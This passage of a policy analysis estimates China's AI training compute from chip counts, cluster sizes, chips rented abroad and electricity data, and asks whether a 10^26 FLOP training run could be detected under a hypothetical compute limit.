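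DeepSeek's own chips are another reason for doubt. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated in early 2025 that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, an affiliated investment firm, for trading, inference, training and research. Those 20,000 chips provide 175 million chip-hours a year. If half went to training and research, that would equal 29% of ChinaTalk's national total, even though DeepSeek isn't one of the five large companies in the estimate.

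Estimates based on the stock of chips are much higher. At 40% to 80% utilization, an average of 0.9 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents would be busy. No one has published what share of that work is training, so the 10% and 40% below are guesses.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents training full time | FLOP per year at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's training hours | 34,000 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 10% of 0.9 million busy chips | 90,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
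| 40% of 1.8 million busy chips | 720,000 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Every chip in the June 2026 total | 2.2 million | 2.7 × 10^28 |

ChinaTalk's figure is only about 1.5% of the theoretical maximum. The figure is probably a minimum, and the true amount could be several times higher.

### How many chips are in large clusters

A national total also doesn't show how the chips are grouped. In ordinary training, the chips working on a model have to combine their results after every step before any can continue. A developer therefore needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and 100,000 chips spread across 100 cities can't easily replace 100,000 in one building.

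Official figures give a rough idea of how many large groups of chips exist. Global Times reports that China had 42 large intelligent computing clusters at the end of 2025, and Gu and Yang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), a CCTV News report, gives MIIT's count of 52 facilities with more than 10,000 chips in June 2026. The number of large sites rose 24% while total capacity rose 37%, so either the average site grew or much of the new capacity went into smaller ones. However, the two counts come from different agencies, and the first covers clusters while the second covers facilities, where the chips may not all be able to work on one model.

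The 52 facilities have at least 10,000 chips each, or 520,000 in total. That would equal about 400,000 H100s, or 18% of the national total, if all the chips were Huawei Ascend 910Cs, but only 78,000 H100s if they were all H20s. These figures are minimums because some sites have far more than 10,000 chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger, for example, had an estimated 113,000 in August 2026.

At 40% of peak, a site at the 10,000-chip threshold would need 293 days to do 10^26 operations with H100s, 385 days with 910Cs and more than five years with H20s. Only the larger sites could finish such a run within a few months.

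The chips are also divided among different owners. Blablová and Rahman calculate that Huawei's chips could in theory do 10^28 operations a year, but they doubt this is enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers share the chips and much of the work is inference. Ownership is divided outside China too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

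The share that could go to training also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. Exceptions include an image model that the Chinese developer Z.ai trained entirely on domestic chips. If pretraining mostly uses Nvidia chips faster than the H20, the relevant stock in ChinaTalk's chip count is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of them smuggled. ChinaTalk is unsure how many of the smuggled chips work in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them.

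### Whether more chips can make up for weaker ones

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks all this matters much less than export-control supporters believe. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Jensen Huang*, that abundant energy makes up for weaker chips, because a country with plenty of power can connect more of them without worrying about how much work each does per watt. He added that China's 7-nanometer chips are essentially comparable to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that developers trained most of today's models on Hopper. When Patel objected that Huawei's chips have slower memory, Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company and has already linked its chips into one giant supercomputer with optical connections.

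ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds by comparing two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest Nvidia models in a few tightly connected data centers. The other has about 7 million chips, mostly older or inference models, and its best 50,000 are scattered. ChinaTalk argues that only the first country can train the next generation of leading models, because of differences in number formats, memory and networks.

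Newer chips can use 4-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles their speed over 8-bit, and comparisons based on 8-bit speeds leave this out. Memory speed determines how long a chip waits for data and matters most for inference. Huawei's 910C can read 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B200. The network is the main problem for training. Eight B200s can read a combined 64 terabytes a second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 with one another. Weaker chips each hold less of the model, so they have to exchange data over the network more often, and each chip added to the cluster contributes less than the one before.

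China looks more like the second country. ChinaTalk's chip count implies that China has about 2.7 physical chips per H100-equivalent, compared with 3.5 in the second country and 0.8 in the first.

Both sides overstate their case. ChinaTalk says the 910C is slightly worse than the H20 for training, although its peak speed is five times as high. That would require the share of its peak speed that the 910C achieves to be less than a fifth of the H20's share. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, which is hard to reconcile with such a large penalty. But tests on one chip can miss problems that appear in a large cluster, and they note that Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips by July 2025. China Telecom and China Mobile have since reported training large models on clusters of about 10,000 Chinese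 chips.

Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 in 2025. Huang also has a commercial interest in the argument, since Nvidia wants permission to sell in China and export controls are harder to justify if China already has enough compute.

The dispute depends largely on the size of the training run. According to *YouTube Research* (2026), a set of notes on the interview, Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on a "fairly mundane amount of fairly mundane capacity" that is abundant in China. Figures Anthropic later published partly support him. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. About 38,000 Ascend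 910Cs could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak, and Huawei makes that many chips in a few weeks.

Mythos itself may have needed more. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26. He guesses that Anthropic's next large model will use about 1.5 × 10^27 in pretraining. That would take about 440,000 H100-equivalents over 100 days, which is a fifth of China's official total for June 2026 and more than five times the estimated capacity of Horinger. Huang's argument is fairly convincing for training runs of 10^26, but the size of individual clusters becomes a serious limit at 10^27.

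### Training across several sites

Developers could get around that limit by splitting a run between data centers. One way to do this is to build very fast links between them. Gu and Yang report that China built more than 70 high-capacity links around the national computing hubs in two years. China Unicom's trial over 300 kilometers kept more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster, and CAICT reports that China Mobile kept more than 98% when it trained a 70-billion-parameter model across centers in Hebei. CAICT doesn't say how many chips either trial used, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for tens of thousands of chips.

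The other way is to send less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites only occasionally average their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that such methods tolerate unreliable connections and differences in the data at each site. It also cites experiments in which the methods became more effective as models grew and, in some settings, beat ordinary training. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a version for training models with more than 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow connections, and describes it as the largest of its kind so far.

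These results haven't yet shown that scattered chips can produce a leading model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that startups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, but that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. The paper also warns that a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. If the methods keep improving, it says, governments could lose the ability to detect large training runs within a decade.

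For China, this means the 52 large facilities are a reasonable guide to where the biggest training runs happen now, but they become a less reliable guide each year. It would also make China's smaller centers more useful for training than they have been so far, at least where the chips and software match.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese developers could also train models on the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates they rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million, and describes the lower one as more likely if press reports are accurate. The upper bound is far above anything reported.

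ChinaTalk says that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably prevents Chinese companies from using these chips for large-scale training. A reader disputes this in the comments and seems to be right. Latency matters between chips working on the same model. If all the chips are in one building in Malaysia, engineers in Beijing can start the run and download the finished model without slowing the training. The reader suggests that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

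Rented chips may be among the best Chinese companies have for training, since the Southeast Asian data centers contain newer Nvidia models than China can legally import. About 12,000 B200s, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, could do 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak. Those chips would be 3% of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate for chips abroad. Because the run would use Malaysian electricity, it would not appear in any Chinese power statistic.

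### Looking for one training run in the electricity data

Suppose that governments agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and that an inspector had only China's published statistics to check for violations. A developer that wanted to finish such a run in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 H100s.

At 1.75 kW each, they would draw about 51 MW. The table compares this with the 13.3 GW that internet data services used in October 2026 and the roughly 0.68 GW that Datong's data centers drew on average in 2025.

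| Chip | Number needed | Power (MW) | Share of internet data services load | Share of Datong's data-center load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 29,000 | 51 | 0.4% | 7% |
| Ascend 910C | 38,000 | 76 | 0.6% | 11% |
| H20 | 195,000 | 196 | 1.5% | 29% |

The H100 run, at 51 MW, is too small to detect in the national data. The National Energy Administration's October figure for internet data services, 9.9 billion kilowatt-hours, is rounded to the nearest 0.1 billion, and the rounding alone could hide a constant load of 67 MW. The category's average load also fell by about 300 MW between September and October, six times the power of the run. At the past year's growth rate, the category's load increases by 51 MW in less than a week.

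A run on H20s would draw almost four times as much power, but it is much less likely because it would need 13% of all the H20s Nvidia sold in China to work together on one model.

The run might barely raise electricity use if the developer moves chips from inference to training. If the chips were idle but switched on, the servers were already drawing about a third of their full power, so the increase would be closer to 34 MW than 51 MW. A developer could also halve the power needed by spreading the run over 200 days.

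Local data are better, but the figures that cities publish are not detailed enough. A 7% increase in Datong would stand out in monthly readings, but a new cloud campus could look the same, since the city's data-center electricity use grew about 40% in 2025. Datong's published figure is annual, and over 100 days the H100 run would use 0.12 billion kilowatt-hours, only 2% of the city's total for the year. Splitting the run equally among three cities would cut the load in each to 17 MW.

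Even a complete halt to training might not be visible in national statistics. If ChinaTalk's training estimate is right, all training in China draws an average of only about 0.1 GW, assuming 3 kW per H100-equivalent. That is less than the change in load from September to October. If 720,000 H100-equivalents were training full time, stopping them would cut the load by up to 2.2 GW, which should be visible unless their owners used them for something else.

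Anthropic's statement makes the problem harder because it suggests that a limit of 10^26 FLOPs is too high to catch many capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point about regulation, and that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOPs on H100s needs about 2,900 chips and 5 MW, or 0.04% of the load of internet data services. Any of the 52 large facilities could host it, as could many smaller ones.

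Barnett (2025) expects continued algorithmic progress to limit what governments can achieve by controlling compute, since developers will need less of it for the same capability. Developers can also improve a model without repeating its pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and it attributes the gains to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). An inspector who looked only for new pretraining runs would miss such improvements.

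Checking a limit of either size would require records from individual data centers. A cluster of 29,000 H100s would use most of the electricity at its site, and hourly power readings could show whether its load was steady, as in training, or followed users' daily activity. Operators' job logs would also record how long a run lasted and how many chips it used.
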